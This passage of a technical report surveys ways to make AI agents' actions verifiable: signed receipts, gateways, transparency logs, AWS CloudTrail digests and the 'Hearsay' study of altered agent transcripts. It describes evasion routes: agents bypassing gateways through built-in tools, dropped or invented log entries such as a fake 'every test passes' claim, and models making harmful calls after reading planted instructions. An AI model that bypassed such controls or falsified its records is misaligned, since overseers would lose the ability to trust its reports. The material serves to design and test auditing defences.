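If someone changes the stored input, the receipt stays intact, but the altered text no longer matches the input hash in the receipt. A checker can detect the mismatch only by hashing the stored copy.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 33 — Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* demonstrates a chain of three receipts, for two permitted file reads and one forbidden deletion. Its verifier works offline and reports the position of any break in the chain. Microsoft cites Farley's draft for the design of its signed envelope, but each link in Microsoft's chain covers only the contents of the previous receipt and omits the signature. Farley includes the signature because otherwise an operator could re-sign an old receipt, for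 example after changing keys, and the chain would not show it. Software written for one rule would reject links made under the other.

The checker must also get the public key from a source other than the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would pass. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem.

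Under XAIP, checkers look up the signer's current keys, so a genuine receipt will fail verification if the signer has since replaced its key and removed the old one from its published list. An investigator working a year after the event would need an archive of old keys.

### What the caller's co-signature establishes

The translator sends the orchestrator the line from step 2 to sign. The orchestrator should check that the receipt names it as the caller, that it did delegate a call to this tool, and that the input hash matches the input it sent. It can decline to sign, in which case the receipt carries only the translator's signature.

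Two valid signatures bind both parties to the same record. The translator can't later produce a co-signed version with a different input, and the orchestrator can't easily deny accepting the original. Without the co-signature, a receipt is only the translator's claim, and a dishonest translator could invent one for a job nobody requested.

According to xkumakichi, the co-signature does not establish that:

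- the caller saw the result or checked the success field
- the tool did the work correctly
- the two parties are independent of each other
- the parties did not collude to describe a call that never happened

An earlier version of the draft claimed that co-signing prevented one party from fabricating a receipt, but the June revision withdrew the claim. In the translation example, the orchestrator could hash the text it received and compare the hash with the receipt, but the draft doesn't require this. If one company runs both agents and manages both keys, the second signature adds almost nothing. The second signature is most useful between parties with opposing interests, such as a customer and a contractor, because neither would readily sign a record that harmed it.

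Farley's format lets outside parties sign supporting evidence, such as a fund administrator's statement that the agent had rights to certain data. But the receipt's signer could name a respected authority that never signed the statement, or sign it with a second key of their own. Farley therefore tells readers to count the evidence as independent only if they obtained the outside party's key separately and know that someone other than the receipt's signer controls it. Even a genuine statement doesn't identify the particular call, so the same statement can appear in many receipts.

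### Receipts as a condition for the next action

An operator can also use receipts to stop an agent from acting on a false belief. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), an anonymous proposal on the publication site Technical Disclosure Commons, describes a gate that blocks an important action unless the agent presents receipts for the required earlier steps. The tool services sign these receipts themselves.

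For example, an operator might require a fresh backup before an agent can delete a database. The agent calls the backup service, which returns a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and response, the caller's identity, the time and a single-use number. The agent attaches the receipt to its deletion request. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the backup is recent and of the same database, and that nobody has used the number before. If any check fails, or if the agent only reports having made a backup, the gate blocks the deletion.

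The proposal also allows rules that require receipts from several independent services, which would help if one was faulty. A single receipt shows only that the backup service gave a particular response, and the backup might still be unusable. Strict gates also block legitimate work whenever a receipt is missing, which could happen often on an unreliable military network.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a related draft, requires the user to sign a statement of what the agent may do and for how long, and the system to publish it to an append-only log before the agent starts the job. The signed statement is good evidence of what the user authorised, but it doesn't record what the agent then did.

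In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) measured how often a gateway with strict rules interferes with legitimate work. The gateway checks who is asking and whether that person may take the action. In a simulated banking test, it allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made after reading planted instructions, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. Both models resisted the attack well enough that it never succeeded even without the gateway, so in this test the gateway made them less useful overall.

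### Checkpoints lodged with outsiders

A chain of receipts doesn't show how many it should contain, so if an operator removes the last five, every remaining signature and link still passes verification. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, since the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would want to hide. The remedy is to sign the number of receipts and the latest hash, and give both to someone the operator can't control. Farley leaves the choice of recipient to each user.

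Kodathala's gateway runs on a separate host that the agent has no credentials for, and it keeps a hash-chained log of every decision. It can supply the latest hash to be kept elsewhere, such as in locked cloud storage or a transparency log.

Kodathala reports that each decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, including two encrypted database writes. The lowest figures, around 0.006 milliseconds, seem too short to include those writes and may cover only the check against the rules. A gateway on another machine also adds network delay.

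*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores its checkpoints on a public blockchain. The recorder chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them and publishes a 32-byte hash that covers the new tree and all earlier ones. The events stay off the blockchain.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each event used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 for a plain log, so an agent making one call per second would produce about 44 megabytes a day. The recorder also prepared a checkpoint about once every 100 events, which took about 30 milliseconds and could run in the background.

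The fees depend on how often the operator publishes. For 100,000 events at one per second, the researchers estimated:

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost on a low-fee network | Cost on the main Ethereum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so actual fees will vary. At the low-fee estimates, most operators should be able to afford to publish every few seconds.

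The researchers also edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the Merkle tree caught all of them, but only because the simulated attacker left the tree's stored hashes alone. A real intruder on the same machine could also change those hashes, back as far as the last published checkpoint. Only publishing checkpoints exposed an operator that kept two different, internally consistent versions of the log.

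A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on someone to hold the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties did agree beforehand. An armed force would probably prefer to give the checkpoints to another command or an ally, since regular public entries could reveal when its systems were active. The operator must still preserve the log itself, because a published hash can't restore lost records.

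### Who controls the gateway

Signing at a gateway protects the record from the model, and also from the harness if the harness can't access the gateway's key. But Farley expects the gateway to typically run as a local program alongside the agent, which may then be able to read the key.

The operator usually owns the gateway and can still sign false receipts, which a checkpoint will preserve along with the true ones. Checkpoints do prevent the operator from changing receipts later, which helps when the reason to lie arises only after something has gone wrong. Kodathala's gateway gives outsiders weaker evidence than Farley's format does, because it authenticates users' messages and its own receipts with HMACs, which the operator could forge.

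Calls that bypass the gateway leave no receipt. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in command line, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without contacting the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking program can warn the operator that built-in tools duplicate those behind the gateway, though the operator has to run it and act on the warning. The operator can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials, so a protected service would refuse the call.

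By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the runtime to make the call, so its log has the same gap as Farley's decision receipts. If the gateway forwards the call itself, it can also record the response.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their log is complete. They propose hosting the gateway on hardware that can attest to the software it runs. An outsider could then confirm that the operator had not modified the gateway, but would still need evidence that the agent could not reach its tools by another route.

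## Receipts signed by the service that was called: Sello and cloud provider logs

An operator can sign false receipts with a gateway it owns, but it usually doesn't own the shop, mail server or database that its agent calls. These services receive each request directly and can sign with their own keys. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposed Sello, a protocol in which each service signs a record of every call it receives, encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log.

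The design resembles Apple's network for finding lost items. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its position in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. In Sello, the services that an agent calls report on the agent, as the iPhones report on the tag.

### How a service issues a Sello receipt

Suppose a company hires a contractor to run an agent that orders spare parts. The company is the owner and the contractor is the operator. The agent carries an authorization token, a signed file that shows services it may act for the company. When the agent places an order, the supplier's software goes through seven steps:

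1. It checks the signature on the token.
2. It carries out the order or refuses it.
3. It writes a record of the call.
4. It encrypts the record with the owner's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted record with the supplier's private key.
6. It sends the result to a transparency log named in the token.
7. It gets back a Merkle proof that the log contains the entry.

The record holds an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a result of "success", "error" or "denied". The action type can be as vague as Figuera's example, "tools/call", which is MCP's label for every tool call. In that case, unless the supplier adds details in an optional field, the company learns only that its agent called some tool there, when it did so, and with what result.

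As with XAIP receipts, the signer also decides what counts as success.

### How the owner's key reaches the service

In step 4 the supplier needs the owner's public key, but most services have no way to look up who owns an agent. Asking the agent would be unsafe, because a compromised agent could supply the operator's key instead. The operator, not the owner, could then read the receipts.

Sello puts the owner's public key inside the authorization token, which the token's issuer signs. If the agent swaps the key, the signature check fails and the supplier rejects the token. Someone who steals the token can use it but can't redirect its receipts.

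This means the owner has to trust the token's issuer. Figuera's security analysis assumes that an attacker lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's private key, but it doesn't mention the issuer's key. A contractor that controlled the issuer could create a second token containing its own public key and have the agent use that token for any calls the contractor wanted to hide. The supplier would issue valid receipts for those calls, but the company could neither find nor read them. An owner who distrusts the operator should issue the tokens or choose an independent issuer.

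### How the owner checks the receipts

To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner's software:

1. hashes the token, which gives a reference that every receipt for that token carries in unencrypted form
2. asks each trusted log for the entries with that reference
3. checks that each receipt names the log that returned it
4. checks the Merkle proof against a root that outside witnesses have confirmed
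5. looks up the service's public key in a registry
6. checks the service's signature
7. decrypts the record with the owner's private key
8. reads the record

A receipt is valid only if steps 3 to 7 all succeed. A dishonest operator can rewrite the agent's own logs and send fake receipts to the transparency log, but the fakes will fail at step 6. The registry is weaker because the current version, which Figuera calls a stopgap, is a single file signed by one trusted party. Anyone who controlled the file could list a false key under a supplier's name.

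The owner can then compare the receipts with the agent's report. According to Figuera, a reported call with no receipt means the agent is lying or the service is colluding. But a receipt can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the service crashing before it sent one, so a missing receipt is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a false report.

Even with encryption, anyone can see which service signed an entry, and anyone who holds the token, including the operator, can find and count that token's receipts. If the owner loses the private key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable.

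### Why revocation depends on the log's time

Suppose a thief steals the supplier's signing key on 1 March, and the supplier revokes the key as of 5 March. On 10 March the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 20 February. Sello uses the time the log added the entry, 10 March, so the owner's software rejects the receipt. If the software relied on the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery as predating the revocation. Receipts that the log added before 5 March remain valid, so a supplier can change keys routinely without invalidating its past receipts.

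Forgeries that the thief logs between 1 and 5 March still pass. The supplier could set the revocation date back to 1 March, but that would also invalidate the genuine receipts from those four days. Owners may use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so a revocation can take another day to reach them. The scheme also depends on the log's operator recording the time honestly.

The rule works less well where the network is unreliable. Suppose an army depot's server signs a receipt at 10:00, during a communications failure, and passes a copy to a nearby unit. The enemy captures the server at noon, and the army revokes the server's key as of that time. If the unit regains contact and submits its copy at 14:00, Sello will reject a genuine receipt because it entered the log after the revocation. To rely on such receipts, the army would need other proof that they existed before noon,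 such as a timestamp from equipment the enemy had not captured.

### Size and speed

A complete Sello receipt is 467 bytes, however large the input and output. Figuera timed the software on a laptop with an Apple M2 processor. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds. A service that handled 1,000 calls per second would need a little under half a processor core to issue the receipts.

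These tests used a mock log inside the same program, so the figures leave out the time needed to submit a receipt to a public log. Figuera's reference log is Rekor, part of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the newer version of Rekor takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches. Figuera suggests that a service answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background, but if the service crashes before submitting it, a completed call may have no receipt.

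### Missing calls, collusion and replay

If an agent calls no service, or only services that don't use Sello, the log stays empty, so the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. In the Replit incident, a receipt from the database supplier would have proved that the agent tried to restore the data, but a missing receipt would have been much weaker evidence that it never tried.

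Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services publish a signed "heartbeat" every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. If the heartbeats stop, someone may be blocking receipts. However, the operator might be able to block the heartbeats too. The heartbeats would also continue normally while an agent did something harmful through an unrelated service.

A service can also collude with the operator. In the spare parts example, the supplier could sign a receipt for an order that nobody placed, and the contractor could bill the company for it. Figuera proposes looking for receipts from other services involved in the same action. A real order might also produce receipts from a bank and a delivery firm, so a receipt from the supplier alone would look suspicious. This check helps only if at least one of the services is honest.

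A dishonest supplier could also sign a second receipt for a genuine order, making one order look like two. Sello's software counts two receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action, input, output and time, to the second. But the supplier writes the time, so it can avoid this rule by giving the second receipt a different time. The rule would also count two genuine, identical calls as one if they were made within the same second.

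### Logs that withhold entries

A Merkle proof shows that the log contains a particular receipt, but not that the log returned every receipt the owner asked for. If 20 receipts match the owner's token and the log returns 10, those 10 will pass every check. The log's operator may have withheld the others, or the search index may be incomplete. The owner may also have missed some by searching only one of several logs.

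Figuera describes three ways to get a complete set:

- **The log signs a statement that its answer is exhaustive.** The statement could be false, but if an omitted receipt turned up later, the owner would have signed evidence against the log's operator.
- **The owner downloads the whole log and searches it.** The log's operator then has no chance to filter the results. But a single service handling 1,000 calls per second would add about 40 gigabytes of receipts a day, so this would be impractical for most owners of a busy public log.
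- **Services send each receipt to several logs.** A dishonest log can't hide a receipt unless all the others hide it too.

The current version of Sello provides none of these, and changes to Rekor have made the problem harder. Version 2 of Rekor removed three things Sello uses: the search index, the signed timestamps and support for the format in which Sello wraps its receipts. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a workaround for the timestamps, in which software gets them from a separate authority and does not sign without one.

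Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as its default log for the foreseeable future, so Sello has more time to adapt. But Figuera warns that even the older index may not support searches by token reference.

A better index could solve much of this. Transparency-Dev's *Verifiable Index* describes an experimental one that works like the index of a book, except that users can check each search result and how the index was built. If it covered token references, a log's operator could not secretly omit matching entries from search results. Sigstore plans to add such an index to Rekor, but Transparency-Dev still treats its own as a side project.

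### From Certificate Transparency to SCITT

Engineers developed transparency logs to deal with false website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that a site claiming to be a bank belongs to the bank. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, which the IETF first described in 2013, authorities submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for certificates for its site that it never requested.

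A team at Google built some of these logs and then wrote a general-purpose version called Trillian. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* lists the Go programming language and Sigstore among Trillian's users. The cryptography engineer Valsorda considers Go's log a better model than Certificate Transparency for understanding newer logs. Google records in Go's log the name, version and hash of every Go software module it fetches. A developer's computer can check for proof that the log contains the module, whereas browsers generally accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate.

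A log doesn't stop anyone from making a harmful entry, so somebody has to look for entries that shouldn't be there. The security company Trail of Bits made this point in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), which describes the company's improvements to a monitoring program for Rekor. NVIDIA wants to watch Rekor for software that was signed under its release identity but that it never released, since that could mean someone had stolen its credentials. An owner who uses Sello would similarly need to check the logs regularly for receipts for work they didn't request.

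The IETF's general standard for such logs is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues extended the roles in Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. An issuer signs a statement, such as a list of the components in a vehicle's software. A transparency service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log. A Sello receipt, by contrast, is the signed statement itself.

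Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements and can submit only some of their statements, or none. They also leave it to others to revoke stolen keys, a gap that Sello's rule about log time addresses.

The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the specification for how software communicates with a SCITT log was with the editors for publication. Figuera sees this specification as a step towards signed, exhaustive search results. The page also showed that the IETF's steering group was due to consider a format for one type of SCITT receipt on 17 December.

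None of the SCITT working group's own documents is specifically about AI agents. The IETF also lists 39 related documents, most of them individual proposals. Fifteen have "agent" in their titles, including one that is a notice that its author has abandoned the idea. The group has therefore settled how to log a signed statement, but not what a statement about an agent's action should contain.

### Why a service would sign

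Figuera writes that Sello's adoption is zero and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The latest release of Sello's Python package, from June 2026, lets a service add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code, and issuing them takes little computing power. A bigger obstacle is probably that a signed receipt gives customers evidence they can use against the service in a dispute.

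Figuera suggests three possible incentives, one of which is regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, and a regulator could specify signed receipts as the format. Services could encrypt each receipt so that both the regulator and the owner could read it. But the Act's logging duties apply to the companies that make and use the AI system, so they wouldn't require an unrelated supplier to sign anything.

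Payment seems more promising. Several companies are building systems that let agents pay for services, and these could release the money only after the service issues a receipt, which would give it an immediate reason to sign, at least for paid calls. The third possibility is that owners would pay more for services that issue receipts, but Figuera expects this to develop slowly because owners would first have to understand what the receipts are worth.

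Certificate Transparency spread because major browsers began to reject certificates that lacked evidence of logging. Birkholz and colleagues advise anyone who relies on SCITT statements to do something similar. The nearest equivalent for agents is a large customer, such as a defence ministry, that makes receipts a condition of its contracts. A customer has less control than a browser, which can refuse a certificate before any harm occurs. An agent's owner discovers a missing receipt only after the agent has acted, and can then withhold payment or block the agent's next action.

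### CloudTrail's signed hourly digests

One type of record signed by the service is already in wide use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, uses a service called CloudTrail to record many of the requests that its customers' software makes. AWS writes the records and delivers them as log files to a storage area that the customer chooses. Delivery takes about five minutes on average, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, but AWS doesn't guarantee this time.

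According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes each log file and delivers a "digest" every hour that lists the files and their hashes. AWS signs the digest with a private key that the customer never holds. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digests form a chain.

A sample in AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* covers the hour from 14:01 to 15:01 on 17 August 2015. It lists one log file, whose hash begins 9bb6196f, and the previous digest, whose hash begins 97fb791c. Suppose an intruder wants to hide a deletion recorded in that log file:

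- If the intruder edits the log file, its hash no longer begins 9bb6196f.
- If the intruder also puts the new hash in the digest, AWS's signature on the digest fails.
- If the intruder deletes the digest, the next one still refers to it.
- If the intruder deletes every digest from that hour onwards, the remaining chain is intact but stops too early.

In the last case, which Farley warned about, someone removes the latest receipts. CloudTrail makes this easier to notice because it issues a digest every hour, even if nothing happened. An empty digest is signed evidence that AWS delivered no log files during that hour, which Sello can't provide. A missing digest doesn't always indicate tampering, since digests can arrive late or out of order after a delivery failure.

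AWS's signature is good evidence in a dispute between an owner and an operator, because AWS rarely has a reason to favour either. It is weaker evidence in a dispute with AWS, because AWS could leave an event out before signing and CloudTrail has no outside witnesses like those of a transparency log. The log files also go to whoever holds the AWS account. If that is the operator, as it often is, the owner has to ask the operator for them, whereas an owner using Sello can get receipts directly from the log.

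A valid log can show which credentials a request used, but not whether an agent or a person sent it. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by giving each agent its own credentials.

### What CloudTrail leaves out by default

CloudTrail divides most activity into management events, which change how an account is set up, and data events, which use or change what the account contains. A new log, which AWS calls a trail, includes only management events unless the customer chooses otherwise. AWS's *Logging data events* lists many kinds of agent activity among the exclusions:

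| Action | Recorded by default |
|---|---|
| Changing a user's permissions | Yes |
| Creating a virtual network | Yes |
| Reading, writing or deleting a stored file | No |
| Changing or deleting an item in a DynamoDB database | No |
| Running a function on AWS's Lambda service | No |
| Using the web browser, code interpreter or gateway in AWS's AgentCore service for agents | No |

A valid chain of digests could therefore omit most of an agent's ordinary work. An agent could delete a thousand customer files without leaving a record in a default trail. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers, so recording an agent that made one call per second would cost about nine cents a day, plus storage.

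CloudTrail records only requests to AWS services that support it, even with every option switched on. An agent that empties a table by sending a command over an ordinary database connection makes no such request, so the customer would need the database's own log.

### Who can switch CloudTrail off

Anyone with the right permissions in an AWS account can stop a CloudTrail trail from logging. CloudTrail then delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the command to stop logging. A reader can therefore usually find out when logging stopped and whose credentials were used to stop it, but not what happened afterwards.

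A customer can also leave logging on and turn off only the digests. In AWS's example, someone turns them off from noon on 2 January until noon on 10 January. CloudTrail still delivers log files in that period but never issues digests for them, so anyone with access to the storage area could edit those files undetected. When the digests resume, they begin a new chain with no link to the old one.

AWS advises customers to reserve the power to stop or delete trails for emergency roles, so an agent shouldn't have it. A company with several AWS accounts can also create one trail for the whole organisation from a central account. An agent in one of the other accounts can't change or delete that trail, whatever permissions it has there. But the central account can still remove the trail from every account, as AWS's *Deleting a trail with the CloudTrail console* notes. An owner who distrusts the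 whole company therefore gains little from this.

AWS also keeps a separate history of each account's management events for 90 days. Customers can't edit it, and changes to their trails don't affect it. An investigator who checks it within that time can see many of the changes made to an account while its trail was off. But the history contains no data events, so it would not show which files an agent had read or deleted.

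## An experiment with a second record kept outside the agent's software

Receipts from a service or a cloud provider cover only the requests that reach it. Much of an agent's work, such as editing files and running tests, happens on the agent's machine, where the harness usually keeps the only record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not present at a run could check that record, and whether a second record kept by separate software would help. They released the study in September 2026 and added experiments in November.

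### An audit of sixteen agent frameworks

The researchers first examined how sixteen open-source harnesses, mostly for coding, keep their records. The sample included OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. They left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

A framework passed only if it kept an append-only log that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. None of the sixteen passed. Three kept an append-only audit log, but readers had to trust the harness to rely on it, and the other thirteen had no suitable log. Receipts like those of NabaOS would also have failed, because the harness signs them.

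In a separate rating, fourteen of the sixteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal use. One of the other two, DeepSeek's harness, computes a checksum over its own record, which reveals accidental damage but not a false entry.

Claude Sonnet 5 did the audit by reading each framework's code three times, and it had to cite a file and line for every judgement. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and also found no framework that passed. People rechecked 33 of the audit's judgements on other questions and agreed with 26, but they did not recheck this finding. It is probably right, since two companies' models reached it independently. It applies to popular coding tools, not to gateways and runtimes designed to issue receipts.

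### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

An ordinary harness such as SWE-agent can leave tool calls out of its record without anyone intending it. In 28 runs, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and the saved record lacked 37 of them (9%). At least one call was missing in 19 of the runs.

Of the 37 missing calls, 21 came from responses in which the model requested several tools at once. SWE-agent discarded these calls, sent the model an error message and prompted it to try again. Another 14 included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The model received error messages in both cases, but the record kept neither the calls nor the errors. The researchers could not explain the other two calls.

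SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, which therefore changed nothing. But a refused call can still be important evidence. In the Replit incident, for example, a failed attempt to restore the database would have been.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. A harness may never run a command that the model requested, or may return only part of the output, and the agent's transcript may not show either fault. Its remedy is a monitor that records calls between functions inside the harness, so that developers can find and fix these faults.

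SWE-agent was unusual among the harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested. They examined 395 unaltered records and found that 33 had missing or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those 33 records.

### How the study worked

The main experiment used five harnesses: aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent. The researchers ran each harness twice on each of fourteen tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. These models are no longer current.

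In each task, the agent had up to seven minutes to repair a software fault, starting from a failing test. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that wrote data when it should have changed nothing. The other six used real bugs from open-source projects.

A program then made altered copies of 115 records from the Claude runs. It removed an entry from 46 copies, rewrote an entry in 28 and added an invented entry to 41. One kind of rewrite changed a test result from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The researchers kept refining the program until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

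The readers were three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each received one record at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the code changes at the end of the run. The benchmark's own software had produced the test output and the list.

The readers had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault, state whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote supporting passages, and a program labelled each passage according to who had written it. Thirty-three volunteers did parts of the same work for comparison.

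### A hash chain that verified a false record

The researchers also tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that writes false entries from the start. They modified aider and ran it 28 times. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that "every test passes".

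The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, since it had hashed exactly what aider wrote.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records containing the invented paragraph. When asked what had happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own words in all 14 cases. When the researchers instead asked whether the record was a faithful account, it identified the paragraph as false in all 14, because the record contained no output from the supposed tests. An auditor who asks directly whether a record is faithful will therefore catch some falsehoods, at least those that lack the evidence a true statement would have.

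The direct question didn't help with omissions. Claude rejected as unfaithful 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11 of 14 honest records, which made its answers nearly useless.

### What readers could tell from the record

The readers did much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the software than at judging the record itself:

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records it noticed | Unaltered records it flagged |
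|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers | 79% | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly contained useful information, since none of the models named the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. The exact scores depend on the grader, however. The table uses the majority verdict of three grading models, and Claude's score would range from 72% to 97% if only one of them were used.

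All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own account, such as the output of a test. This standard is generous, because the harness had usually recorded that output too. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from text the harness had not written, all of them from the two documents the benchmark supplied.

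Although Gemini noticed the most alterations, it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records, so its warnings were weak evidence of an alteration. Claude was the most useful reader because it rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about half of the alterations. Claude noticed 66% of the invented entries and 39% of the omissions.

Giving the readers a second record did not solve this. It changed the share of faults they named by at most about two percentage points, and barely changed the share of their evidence that was corroborated. The researchers therefore used a program to compare the two records.

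### How the second writer works

Any harness has to call the model and act on the machine it runs on. Dai and colleagues collected their second record at these two points. A proxy (a program that relays messages) logs every request from the harness to the model and every reply. A monitor logs every process that starts on the machine and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness. A hash chain links the ledger's rows, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

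The proxy also captures most tool results, because the harness sends each one to the model in its next request.

To check a run, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result.
2. It looks in the record for each unit in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
3. It looks in the ledger for each unit in the record. If one has no match, someone invented or rewrote it.
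4. It ignores a short list of exceptions, such as error messages that the harness legitimately writes itself.

In the 14 runs with the invented paragraph, the ledger ended with the model's last reply, so the paragraph had no match and step 3 reported it every time. Step 2 reported the missing reply in all 14 of the other runs, and the researchers also used it to discover SWE-agent's missing calls.

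The exceptions depend on where text appears in the record, not on its wording. An early draft of the exceptions for aider excused any block containing certain error messages, but the researchers dropped it because a harness could have hidden a false entry by including one of those messages.

A separate program also copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it. If anyone edits the original later, it will no longer match the copy. Comparing the two necessarily exposed all 115 altered records, but it can't expose entries that were false when the harness first wrote them.

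*AgentSight* (2025) had already watched agents from outside. It records an agent's traffic with its model and its activity on the machine from within the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Dai and colleagues added the two-way comparison with the harness's own record and measured how well it worked. The main mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format.

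### How many alterations the checks found

The researchers tested the checks on several sets of records:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider runs with false entries from the start | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 before the researchers added exceptions |
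| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs should be read with caution because the researchers adjusted the checks after seeing the alarms. With only the exceptions listed in advance, the checks wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, 27 of them from SWE-agent. Most of these alarms occurred because a run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy and has no match in the ledger. The researchers had already made an exception for this in one record format. They then extended it to two more formats, which, together with their other changes, reduced the false alarms to 1.

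The researchers published the rules and exceptions for the GPT-5.5 runs before the first run. The checks found all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarms. This is the strongest result in the study, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the records. The checks also flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared each one with the ledger from a different task, which shows that the rules were strict enough to detect a mismatch.

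With cline and opencode included, there were no false alarms in 140 records, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of around 2%. The count of 52 alterations for those two harnesses depends on a later correction. The preregistered scoring program couldn't read opencode's database export properly and recognised only 3 of its 8 omissions. With the export decoded, the same check found all 8.

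The checks raised no false alarms, but in 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 records they reported calls that SWE-agent had left out. The researchers count these as correct findings because the calls really were missing. An auditor would still have to investigate each case, since the checks can't distinguish a careless omission from a deliberate one.

The 37 alarms also give an idea of how much upkeep the rules need. Each record format needs its own rule and possibly its own exceptions, and a new version of a harness may change the format. An organisation using many agents would have to maintain these rules and test them on honest runs before relying on them.

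Dai and colleagues also tested the checks against an adversary with access to the rules, a model that wrote 100 false entries over two rounds. The original check caught 65 of them. A repaired version caught all 50 entries from the second round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records that the original check had passed.

### When the harness also misleads the model

The model side of the ledger records what the harness sent to the model, whether or not that information was true. If a harness gives the model a false test result and writes the same result in its own record, the ledger and the record will match.

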